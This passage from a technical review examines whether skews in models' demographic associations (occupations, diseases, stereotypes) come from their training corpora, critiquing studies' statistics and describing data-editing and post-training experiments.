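| | Surgeons | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model A | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Both models have a correlation of exactly 1 with the corpus. Yet model A amplifies the skew, while model B has as many female surgeons as male ones and over-represents women elsewhere. The correlation shows only how consistently the responses rise with the data. An auditor who wants to know how far they rise can fit the line

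response share = a + b × data share

The slope, b, is 1.5 for model A and 0.5 for model B. A model with a slope above 1 exaggerates the differences between occupations, and one with a slope below 1 compresses them. The responses match the data only if the slope is 1 and the intercept, a, is zero. A model with a slope of 1 could still make the share of women roughly 20 percentage points higher than in the data for every occupation.

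### Stereotypes beyond occupations

To test for associations that pronoun counts can't measure, such as a link between a nationality and laziness, Yahia and colleagues used two sets of sentence pairs, StereoSet (2,106 pairs) and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs). The sentences in a pair differ in only a few words, such as whether Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. Decoding settings do not affect the score because it is calculated from the model's probabilities.

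They then used the PMI differences described earlier to check whether the corpus favoured the same sentence. They used a sample of the pretraining data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model with a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). For Pythia 1B, they used about the first 21 billion tokens of The Pile that the model had trained on.

A plain correlation between the PMI difference and the model's preference could mislead. If "lazy" is a more common word than "diligent", a model may give it a higher probability whatever the country. Yahia and colleagues controlled for this with a partial Spearman correlation, which has three steps:

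1. Replace the PMI differences, the model's preferences and the control variables with their ranks across all the pairs.
2. Use the ranks of the control variables to predict the ranks of the PMI differences, and separately those of the preferences.
3. Correlate the errors of the two predictions, which are the parts that the controls can't explain.

The controls were the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the difference and sum of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in length.

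There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards (0.1% of the way through OLMo 2's pretraining and 1.4% of the way through Pythia's), it was consistently positive and significant for both models and both sets of pairs. In the finished base models, the correlation was also positive within most individual types of bias, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. It stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training. With about 2,000 pairs, a correlation of only 0.05 would be significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the correlation is strong.

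Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model has to learn in order to predict text. In support, they report that the bias score rose as OLMo 2 got better at predicting the last word of a passage. Across sets of pretraining checkpoints, the overall correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.96 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.80 to 0.91 on StereoSet. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that climb early in training and then level off will correlate strongly. They also relate a model's bias to its ability rather than to its corpus, so the correlation with PMI bears more directly on the role of the data.

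The untrained model's scores show why the controls matter. Before training, OLMo 2 1B rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 46% of all CrowS-Pairs, but in only 21% of the pairs about religion. The model had not yet seen a corpus, so the low religion score must come from features of the sentences, such as their length or how they are split into tokens. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had risen to 43%. An auditor who compared 43% with 50% would conclude that the model was biased against religious stereotypes, although training had made it much more likely to favour them.

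The same corpus does not always produce the same skew. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that trained on identical data but started from different random numbers and read the data in a different order. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged only from 49% to 53%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, a difference of 14 out of 72 pairs. No measurement of the corpus could have predicted those differences, so an auditor should be cautious about attributing a result for a single category to the data when only one trained model is available.

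### A comparison with image models

For image models, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how well the data predicts the skew. Their paper, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied a public dataset of about 400 million images with captions. They used automatic tools to find people in the images and label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million of them. Then they took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of images that showed women, counting only images that had the word in the caption and showed either only men or only women.

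Girrbach and colleagues compared these shares with the behaviour of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The model's bias for "sailor", for example, was the difference between how well the word matched pictures of women and pictures of men. Across 2,261 words, the correlation between data and model was 0.75, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on the set of test pictures (R² of 0.57 to 0.71). They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, produce 100 images for each word, and found a correlation of 0.80 for both.

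They summarise these results by saying that 60–70% of the models' gender bias can be linearly predicted from the data. That percentage (R²) is the share of the variation between words that the data accounts for. It would be the same if the proportion of women in Stable Diffusion's images had been 10 percentage points lower for every word, so it doesn't measure how much of the skew the data caused. Fitting more flexible curves raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

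Some of the correlation could come from the labelling. Girrbach and colleagues trained their gender classifier partly on labels from a model in the same family as the one that labelled Stable Diffusion's images. They also note that the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If both tools labelled a half-hidden figure in a hard hat as a man, the same mistake would enter the labels for the data and the responses and make the two look more alike. Pronoun counts in text carry less of this risk because pronouns such as "he" and "she" mark gender explicitly.

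### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation between a model's responses and its corpus does not show that the skew came from that corpus. Most large collections of English text probably link nursing to women and construction to men, as does the workforce itself, so a model trained on any of them would correlate with all the others. For example, Stable Diffusion's developers trained the tested versions on parts of LAION-5B, but the output of those versions had a correlation of 0.80 with LAION-400M, a smaller dataset. An auditor can test for this by repeating the calculation with a different corpus and with labour statistics. If the model's own corpus predicts the responses no better than these do, the correlation is weak evidence that the skew came from that corpus in particular.

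A correlation also does not identify which feature of the text causes the skew. A model could associate surgeons with men because "he" often follows "surgeon", or because surgeons appear in text about golf and the military, where most of the people are men. Girrbach and colleagues point out that indirect links like the second also influence a model's bias, but they did not measure them. Replacing half the male pronouns in the surgeon documents would remove the direct link but might leave the indirect one.

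The remaining correlation in a tuned model is especially hard to interpret because it could be left over from pretraining, or the post-training data could contain the same stereotypes. *How far can bias go?* did not analyse its tuning data in depth, so either explanation is possible. To establish that the documents cause the skew, researchers have to change them, retrain the model and see whether its responses change.

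## When do a model's responses depart from its training data?

An auditor may find a skew in a corpus that does not appear in the model's responses, or find that the responses are skewed in the opposite direction. The model may have learned something that counts from the corpus missed, other training may have changed it, or one of the measurements may be wrong. Medicine is a good field for studying these mismatches because health surveys provide a third figure for comparison, the actual rate of a disease in each group.

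### Diseases in the corpus, the model and the population

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared in The Pile within 250 tokens of words for six racial and ethnic groups and three genders. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families pretrained only on The Pile. For each disease, they inserted each group into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]", and ranked the groups by the average score the model gave the sentences. For 15 diseases, they could also rank the groups by actual rates in the United States.

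They compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was close to zero between the models' rankings and the actual rates. The models' rankings usually matched the corpus better, especially for gender, but still not very closely. White people were the racial group mentioned most often in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, yet the models often ranked Black people first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the corpus Indigenous people were second from last for 86 diseases. Both the models and the corpus put Pacific Islanders last.

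This disagreement arises partly because the counts in The Pile are totals, which tend to be higher for large groups, while the health figures are rates within each group. The table shows the difference for diabetes. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying each rate by the group's share of the US population.

| Group | Mentions with diabetes in The Pile | Rate per 10,000 members of the group | Patients per 10,000 US residents |
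|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 497 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 158 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 67 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 247 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 16 |

The corpus has a τ of −0.8 with the rates, which looks like a nearly complete reversal, but a τ of 0.6 with the number of patients. Nine of the ten test sentences are about risk, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", so a model with perfect medical knowledge would rank Indigenous people first for diabetes, contrary to the corpus counts.

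The models' scores can also be misleading because they may favor one group regardless of the disease, which is clearest in models trained on other data. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English and Black people first for all 89 in French. A ranking that never changes with the disease probably reflects how readily the model produces the group's name in that kind of sentence. Such a ranking can still have a positive τ by chance. Mistral 7B ranked men first for every disease in French and scored 0.20 because men have the higher rate for nine of the 15 diseases with survey data. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases would remove this general preference and leave the links to particular diseases.

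*Seeds of Stereotypes* made a similar comparison for 18 diseases, using RedPajama and patient cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term within the 100-word window. Of those terms, 46% were counted as Black and 38% as white, whereas white terms were more common in The Pile. The two studies used different corpora and keyword lists, and either difference could explain the reversal. Both studies also counted "white" and "black" without checking whether the words referred to people. Chen and colleagues tried software that could distinguish white patients from white blood cells, but it was too slow to run on the whole corpus.

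GPT-4 sometimes exaggerated the skew in RedPajama. Relative to actual patients, RedPajama slightly over-represented Black people with hypertension and Asian people with hepatitis B, and GPT-4 over-represented both by far more. RedPajama under-represented Hispanic people with tuberculosis, but GPT-4's cases over-represented them.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* suggests that a model may link a group to a disease through an intermediate topic such as poverty. Suppose 30% of documents about one group mention poverty, compared with 10% of documents about another, and that tuberculosis appears in 5% of documents that mention poverty and 0.5% of those that don't. A model that combined these two patterns would predict tuberculosis in 1.85% of documents about the first group and 0.95% of documents about the second, even if a count of co-occurrences found no document that mentioned either group together with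 the disease.

That explanation is plausible, but the tuberculosis result can't confirm it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company knows whether Hispanic patients were under-represented there too. Post-training could also have produced the association.

### Opposite results from the same corpus

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) removed the uncertainty about the corpus by training their own models. They trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) on each of three corpora of 89 billion tokens. One corpus was HC4, their new collection of medical papers and guidelines, and the other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, were general text. The nine models were tiny, with 124 to 179 million parameters.

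To test them, the researchers adapted exam questions about patients in pain and ended each with "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They measured how stating the patient's ethnicity changed the probability of each of nine opioids, and applied a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The table shows the results for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native. Each figure is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became less likely.

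| Corpus | GPT-2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | −3 | +9 | +6 |
| SlimPajama | −1 | +6 | −5 |
| FineWeb | −9 | +8 | −3 |

When trained on FineWeb, GPT-2 made all nine opioids less likely, while Llama made eight more likely and none less likely. No count of FineWeb could have predicted both results. For this group, the architecture predicted the direction better than the corpus did, since GPT-2 scored below zero with all three corpora and Llama scored above zero with all three. This was not true of every group, because all three models trained on FineWeb leaned towards fewer opioids for Asian patients.

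Maslenkova and colleagues do not determine the cause. Each cell describes a single model, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed, as they did when Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia. The score also counts drugs without measuring how much their probabilities changed, and those changes may not be independent. In the FineWeb version of GPT-2, stating this ethnicity also made seven of ten non-opioid painkillers less likely, so the phrase may have made the model less likely to name any painkiller, rather than changing which one it chose. Larger models might agree with one another more, but the researchers did not have the computing power to check this.

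### Is the bias in ClinicalBERT "model-generated"?

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that bias in ClinicalBERT, a medical model, is "predominantly model-generated rather than data-inherited". ClinicalBERT predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Soetan took 98 sentences from hospital notes, inserted one of eight combinations of race and gender, and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed", with white men as the comparison group.

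Soetan then checked whether each significant difference had the same direction as the word's skew in notes about patients of that race. Of 32 significant differences, 21 had the opposite direction, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in those about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan calls this amplification, but "reversal" is a better term for a skew that changes direction.

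The statistical evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. The headline figure is 32, but the paper's tables list only 17 significant results. Soetan reports that all 17 passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, yet the largest p-values among them are 0.050. Results that close to the threshold can pass only if every test in the correction was significant, so the correction apparently excluded the nonsignificant tests. The paper does not state how many tests there were, but its word lists and seven comparison groups allow for up to 119. With that many, about six would be significant by chance, and only three of the 17 results would clearly pass the correction. All three are lower probabilities of "requested" or "agreed" for Black patients.

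The corpus figures also seem to come from a very small sample, although the full collection has about 2 million notes. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, or one occurrence in 2,100 tokens. (The figures would also fit percentages of 21 notes.) By the same arithmetic, the sample for Black patients has about 13,000 tokens. Sixteen of the 17 listed results can be compared with these rates, and 13 of them contradict the corpus. Seven of those 13 would match the corpus if the sample had contained one more or one fewer occurrence of the word.

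Even exact frequencies would not have measured quite what the model learned from, because Soetan grouped notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, which the model never saw. A note about a Black patient may not mention race, so it would teach the model nothing about the word "Black". The better comparison is how often "refused" appears near "Black" in the notes themselves.

The most serious objection is that ClinicalBERT was trained on other text before the hospital notes. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) built one version from BERT and another from BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical research papers, and then trained both on the notes. Soetan tested Bio_ClinicalBERT, whose name matches the version built from BioBERT. An association that contradicts the notes could therefore come from the earlier text.

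A model can complete a sentence about a patient differently by race without having learned from hospital notes. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested SciBERT, which had learned only from scientific text, on a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent". SciBERT sent the patient to hospital when the sentence described them as white or Caucasian, and to prison when it described them as Black, African or African American. This is a single illustrative sentence, but running Soetan's 98 sentences through BioBERT would be an easy way to look for similar differences in that model. If BioBERT already had the same differences, neither the hospital notes nor some tendency of the model to invent bias created them.

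Later training can also move a model's responses away from its pretraining data. In English, the base version of Mistral 7B ranked white people first for 38 of the 89 diseases that Chen and colleagues tested. After fine-tuning on English conversations, it did so for 87. In Spanish, the number rose only from 38 to 42. The full rankings in English barely changed, so the jump probably reflects two groups with similar scores swapping places. An auditor who looked only at the top group would greatly overestimate how much the model had changed.

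### Preferences in sentences without gendered words

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, looked for gender skew in sentences where nothing in the training corpus seemed to explain it. They scored each word by how much more strongly it was associated with "she" than with "he" in The Pile, using the difference between its PMIs with the two pronouns (δ). They kept only sentences in which every word scored near zero, such as "We appreciate that he's here", and paired each with a version that swapped the pronoun. ChatGPT wrote most of the sentences, and the rest came from two existing tests about occupations. Six people checked samples of the generated sentences and, on average, judged 97% of them neutral. A model passed on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

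The 28 models passed on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. A stricter limit on gendered words hardly changed the results for the generated sentences. Belem and colleagues conclude that the bias does not come only from gendered words and may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data.

However, their score leaves out how common each pronoun is overall. Written in terms of counts, it is

δ(word) = log [(count with "she" / count with "he") / (total "she" / total "he")]

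Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" in the whole corpus, and also twice as common near "appreciate". The two ratios cancel, so δ is zero. A model that matched the corpus would still make the sentence with "he" about twice as probable as the one with "she", and would fail the test. The response skew would come from a representation skew, which δ is designed to exclude.

This could explain why every model preferred "he" in the sentences about occupations, but not why some preferred "she" in others. Pythia 12B, which trained on The Pile, favoured "he" by 55 percentage points in the occupation sentences but "she" by 21 points in the shortest generated ones. Other models differed even on the same sentences, with MPT 30B favouring "she" by 58 points and Mixtral favouring "he" by 52. Neither trained on The Pile alone, so the counts may not describe their data well.

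Small associations could also add up. Even at the strictest limit on δ, 0.65 in either direction, a word is linked to one pronoun 1.9 times as strongly as to the other if the logarithms are natural, and two such words could together favour it by a factor of 3.7. A phrase such as "that she's here" may also be common even if none of its other words is gendered. An auditor could use an index of the corpus to count both versions of each phrase. If the phrase counts predicted the models' preferences, the mismatch would have come from counting single words.

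### When the response test is at fault

A mismatch can also arise because the test of the responses is unreliable. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loan applications and emergency department patients. Most requests combined 12 base profiles for each setting with 40 names chosen to suggest a race and gender. The models rated one profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles.

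An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In the rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's standing by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the study can't establish that list order matters more than demographics, but the effect of list order is evidently large enough to distort an audit.

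The researchers also tested what their analysis could miss by planting artificial disparities in the emergency rankings. It recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, the latter with an interval that included zero. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one only for job applications, not for loans or emergencies.

In one of the study's own checks, which used reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. But the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. On shared applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. An auditor who had already found a skew against Black people in the training data might have taken the false gap as confirmation.

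Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked four applications equal every time when only the race suggested by the name differed. This does not show that the models failed to learn the associations in their training data, which the study did not examine. They gave the same equal ranking when only a hobby differed, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A full application also leaves less room for a learned association than an open request for a story about a surgeon, so the same model could treat identical applicants equally and still make nearly every fictional surgeon a man.

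Noise in either measurement also weakens the correlation between data and responses. A standard formula from statistics gives the approximate size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the counts × reliability of the response scores)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If it is 0.9 for the counts and 0.4 for the responses, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the data explains little. The auditor can estimate the reliability of the responses by splitting the prompts into two halves and comparing the results. More prompts reduce random noise, but they don't remove a consistent error such as always listing the same group first.

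### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result from a further check.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable response test | Change the wording and order, and plant a known disparity | The skew changes direction, or the test misses the planted disparity |
| Wrong counts | Resolve ambiguous words and count the quantity the prompt asks about | The new counts agree with the responses |
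| Earlier training | Give the same prompts to the model before it trained on the audited corpus | The skew is already there |
| Later training | Compare checkpoints before and after each stage | The skew appears or changes at one stage |
| Indirect association | State the intermediate topic in the prompt, such as the patient's income | The difference between groups shrinks |
| Architecture or chance | Train several models on the same corpus | The models disagree |

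Checking the two measurements should come first because it requires no training and determines whether there is a mismatch to explain. Comparing checkpoints also takes little compute if the developer has released them. Training several models takes much more, and results from small models may not apply to large ones.

Several explanations can be true at once. ClinicalBERT could have inherited an association from research papers, and the sample of hospital notes could also have been too small to show what the notes contain. Calling a bias "model-generated" requires evidence against all the other explanations, including that the bias came from text used in any earlier stage of training.

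Indirect association is the hardest explanation to test, because an auditor can find some intermediate topic for almost any mismatch. If poverty doesn't explain the link between Hispanic patients and tuberculosis, perhaps migration or housing does. The auditor should therefore name the topic before looking at the responses and check that the corpus links it to both the group and the disease. Even then, adding the topic to a prompt gives only suggestive evidence, since the added words may change the response for other reasons. A firmer test would be to change how often the topic appears with the group in the training data and retrain the model.

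## Does changing the data, or training further, remove the skew?

To find out whether particular documents cause a skew, researchers have to train the same model with and without them. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure that needs only a short stretch of training:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the skew at some checkpoint.
2. Go back to an earlier checkpoint and search the documents the model read between the two for those that might be responsible.
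3. Edit those documents and keep everything else the same, including the order.
4. Resume training from the earlier checkpoint on the edited text, with the original training settings.
5. Train again from the same checkpoint on the original text, and compare the two results.

Training must be repeated on the original text because it is not perfectly reproducible. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even from identical starting points and identical data, which they attribute to how the computation is spread over many processors. Training several times on each version of the text shows how large this noise is. Suppose the skew averages 30 points in three runs on the original text and 20 points in three runs on the edited text, with a standard deviation of 4 points in each set. A t-test on the six runs gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the edit had lowered the skew by only 5 points,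 p would be about 0.2, so three runs per version are enough to detect only large effects.

If the skew differs between the two versions, the edited feature is one of its causes, but there may be others.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

An early experiment of this kind used the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data in order, along with 154 checkpoints per model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) took models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from a checkpoint, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. It did the same for the last 21% of training with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

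They tested the models on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs and on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two workers and a pronoun. On WinoBias, they measured how often a model gave the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability. The edit reduced the preference for stereotypes on both tests at every model size, and the reduction was greater in larger models. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage hardly changed.

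These effects are surprisingly large given how little the edit changed the corpus as a whole. If two thirds of the corpus's gendered pronouns are masculine, editing the last 7% lowers the masculine share across all of training to 62%, and editing the last 21% lowers it to about 53%, so masculine pronouns remain the majority in both cases. Text near the end of training therefore seems to have more influence than its share of the corpus suggests, and an auditor who counts pronouns across the whole corpus without regard to order would miss this.

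The edit was also imprecise, because it changed both how often the text mentions women and which jobs they appear with. A model that chose "she" for everyone would pick the stereotyped pronoun for every nurse and for no carpenter. On a test with equal numbers of typically male and typically female jobs, it would score 50% and look unbiased. Separate scores for the two kinds of job would show whether the links between gender and work had weakened or the model had just shifted towards "she".

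### A narrower edit

Nadkarni and colleagues made that separation in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. They gave the models WinoBias sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which worker the pronoun referred to. From the 783 sentence pairs, they selected those in which a model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then searched the training text for documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. In documents about typically male professions, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and in documents about typically female professions, they did the reverse.

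| Model | Stereotype targeted | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

They measured the gap in accuracy between sentences that fitted the stereotype and sentences that contradicted it. Averaged over three repeats of each condition, the gap shrank in all four experiments. Since the edit worked in both directions, a general shift towards "she" can't explain the drop. The gap was larger in the 1B model and fell further, whereas in Pythia the larger models responded more. However, the 1B model trained on edited text for 500 steps and the 7B model for only 150, so the experiment doesn't show how model size affects the result.

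The repeat on the original text is especially important because of how the sentence pairs were selected. At the original checkpoint, the gap on these pairs was 100 points by definition. Some of the wrong answers were probably accidents of one training run, and another run on the same data would get some of them right. Comparing the edited run with the original checkpoint would attribute that improvement to the edit.

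The evidence for the 7B model is weak, with as few as 18 pairs. The edits also came very early, at steps 5,500 to 6,000, about 0.3% of the way through the 1B model's pretraining, and training on the rest of the corpus might restore the stereotype. The experiment is strong evidence that pronouns in documents about a profession influence what a model learns about that profession, but much weaker evidence that editing a small part of a corpus would leave a finished model less biased.

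### Co-occurrence is a cause, but not the only one

The same researchers used facts to test how much learning depends on co-occurrence. A model counts as having learned that Paris is the capital of France if it ranks "Paris" above the other candidate answers. They selected facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. Then they removed documents from the text the model had trained on just before that checkpoint and repeated the training five times.

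In the milder version, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of documents, depending on the model and checkpoint. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In the harsher version, they replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the text, which stopped the learning of those facts entirely. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either version.

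They also moved documents containing both halves of a fact to earlier in training. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

So co-occurrence in recent text helps a model learn a fact, but something else also contributes. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may draw on earlier text, combine separate documents, or learn from similar names. The harsher version doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because replacing nearly half the text changes much more than the mentions.

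Co-occurrence is also only a rough guide to what a model can learn from a document. The researchers had GPT-5 read a sample of matched documents, and only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. Still, removing documents with co-occurring names reduced accuracy on these facts at least as much as removing documents that a standard search method or a trained retrieval model ranked as relevant. This is one reason to use the simple co-occurrence count in an audit.

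If stereotypes work like facts, removing every sentence that links surgeons to men could still leave the indirect links discussed earlier. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test such links for gender.

### Changing the mix of sources

Developers routinely choose which sources to include in a corpus, though few would rewrite its pronouns. Yahia and colleagues examined the effect of that choice with 25 models from DataDecide, a suite for comparing data recipes. Each model has a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens using a different recipe. Some recipes leave a source out of Dolma, and others filter a corpus for quality or blend Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages.

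The models' bias profiles were broadly similar. Their preference for stereotyped sentences ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The table shows the scores for the blends.

| Share from DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

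The CrowS-Pairs score rises with the share of DCLM-Baseline, but the StereoSet score goes up and down. Each score has a margin of error of more than two points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

Other changes to the data improved some bias scores and worsened others. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN, a set of instruction examples, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. The effects of filters also varied by corpus. Keeping the top 10% of documents by one quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points in another.

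To judge such differences, an auditor needs to know how much scores vary between models trained the same way. The ten Pythia models described earlier differ only in their random seed, so the spread of their scores gives an estimate. The table compares the standard deviations of CrowS-Pairs scores, in percentage points.

| Type of bias | Sentence pairs | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
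| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Age | 91 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Religion | 111 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Race | 508 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| All types | 1,677 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Scores for physical appearance varied more between seeds than between recipes, with the highest and lowest seeds 19 points apart. Much of that spread probably comes from the small number of pairs. If ten models had chosen randomly between the sentences in each pair, with probabilities of 57% and 43%, the standard deviation would have been 5.8 points, almost exactly what Yahia and colleagues observed. Supporting a claim that removing a source made a model more biased about appearance therefore requires several runs of each recipe, and they used only one.

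Comparing variances (the squares of the standard deviations) suggests that seeds could account for nearly half the variation between recipes in the overall score, but less than a quarter in the gender score. This comparison is rough because the Pythia models were smaller and trained on different text, but it suggests that recipes affect gender bias more than chance alone would.

The recipe that kept only 3% of DCLM-Baseline, selected by a classifier for educational content, also stands out. It scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered version, a gap about four times the typical difference between two seeds. But the StereoSet score fell by only two points, and a CrowS-Pairs score near 50% does not prove that a model is fair, since an untrained OLMo 2 model scored 46%. The filter may simply have removed the everyday text from which a model learns the words in the test,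 and an auditor would want to rule that out.

Dropping a source usually has little effect on the skew, and arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose one source supplies 100 of the 1,000 surgeon documents in the invented corpus, and 95 of those 100 are about men. Removing it would lower the share of surgeon documents about men only from 80% to 78% (705 of the remaining 900). Changing the mix of sources can make a large difference only when a source is big and differs sharply from the rest.

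An auditor who recommends a new data mix should therefore name the skew it is meant to reduce, use counts from each source to predict the change, and then test several models trained on the mix. Choosing a favourable seed does not replace these steps, because the seeds that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs were not the closest on StereoSet.

### What post-training does to stories about workers

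Changing a pretraining corpus means training a new model, so developers have good reason to hope that post-training will remove the skew. Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B before post-training and after each of its three stages. They asked the model to write short narratives about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. One set of prompts specified the person's gender and the other did not, and each set produced 9,600 narratives.

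When the prompt left gender open, fine-tuning raised the odds that the person was a woman to 2.3 times the base model's. The odds were 2.8 times the base model's after preference training and 3.1 times after the final stage. The 95% intervals for the three stages overlap considerably, so the evidence that the odds kept rising after fine-tuning is weak.

The occupational pattern remained after further training. After controlling for training stage and education, the odds of a woman were more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters. Tripling the odds would raise women's share of an evenly split occupation from 50% to 75%, but their share of a heavily male one from 2% to only 6%. The final model over-represented women relative to the United States workforce in every occupation except the most male-dominated, and the base model already tended to do so.

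The skews in the fine-tuning data described earlier don't explain the change. Part of the rise may come from the prompts. As with OLMo 7B, the base model received an unfinished text to continue, while the later versions received an instruction. The biggest jump came between the base model and the next version, when the prompt changed. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's prompt would show how much of the jump came from training.

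Post-training also created a skew in how varied the narratives were. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model's narratives about women varied slightly more in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the narratives about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women. After the final stage, narratives about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men. This difference did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. A developer who checked only how many women appeared in the responses would see an improvement, or an overcorrection, and miss the difference in variety.

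### What remains inside the model

Yahia and colleagues looked for changes that responses alone can't show. They first measured how often OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs just before and just after post-training.

| Type of bias | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| Nationality | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Race | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 48.4% | 40.9% |
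| All types | 59.8% | 59.7% |

The overall result changed by one sentence pair out of 1,677, because increases for some types cancelled decreases for others.

They then used a method called activation patching on small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations for a pair of sentences, such as one that describes Italy as full of lazy people and one that describes it as full of diligent people. Next, they scrambled the input for "Italy" with random noise. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time, to see which of them brought the stereotyped preference back. The measure is

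recovery = (restored preference − scrambled preference) / (original preference − scrambled preference)

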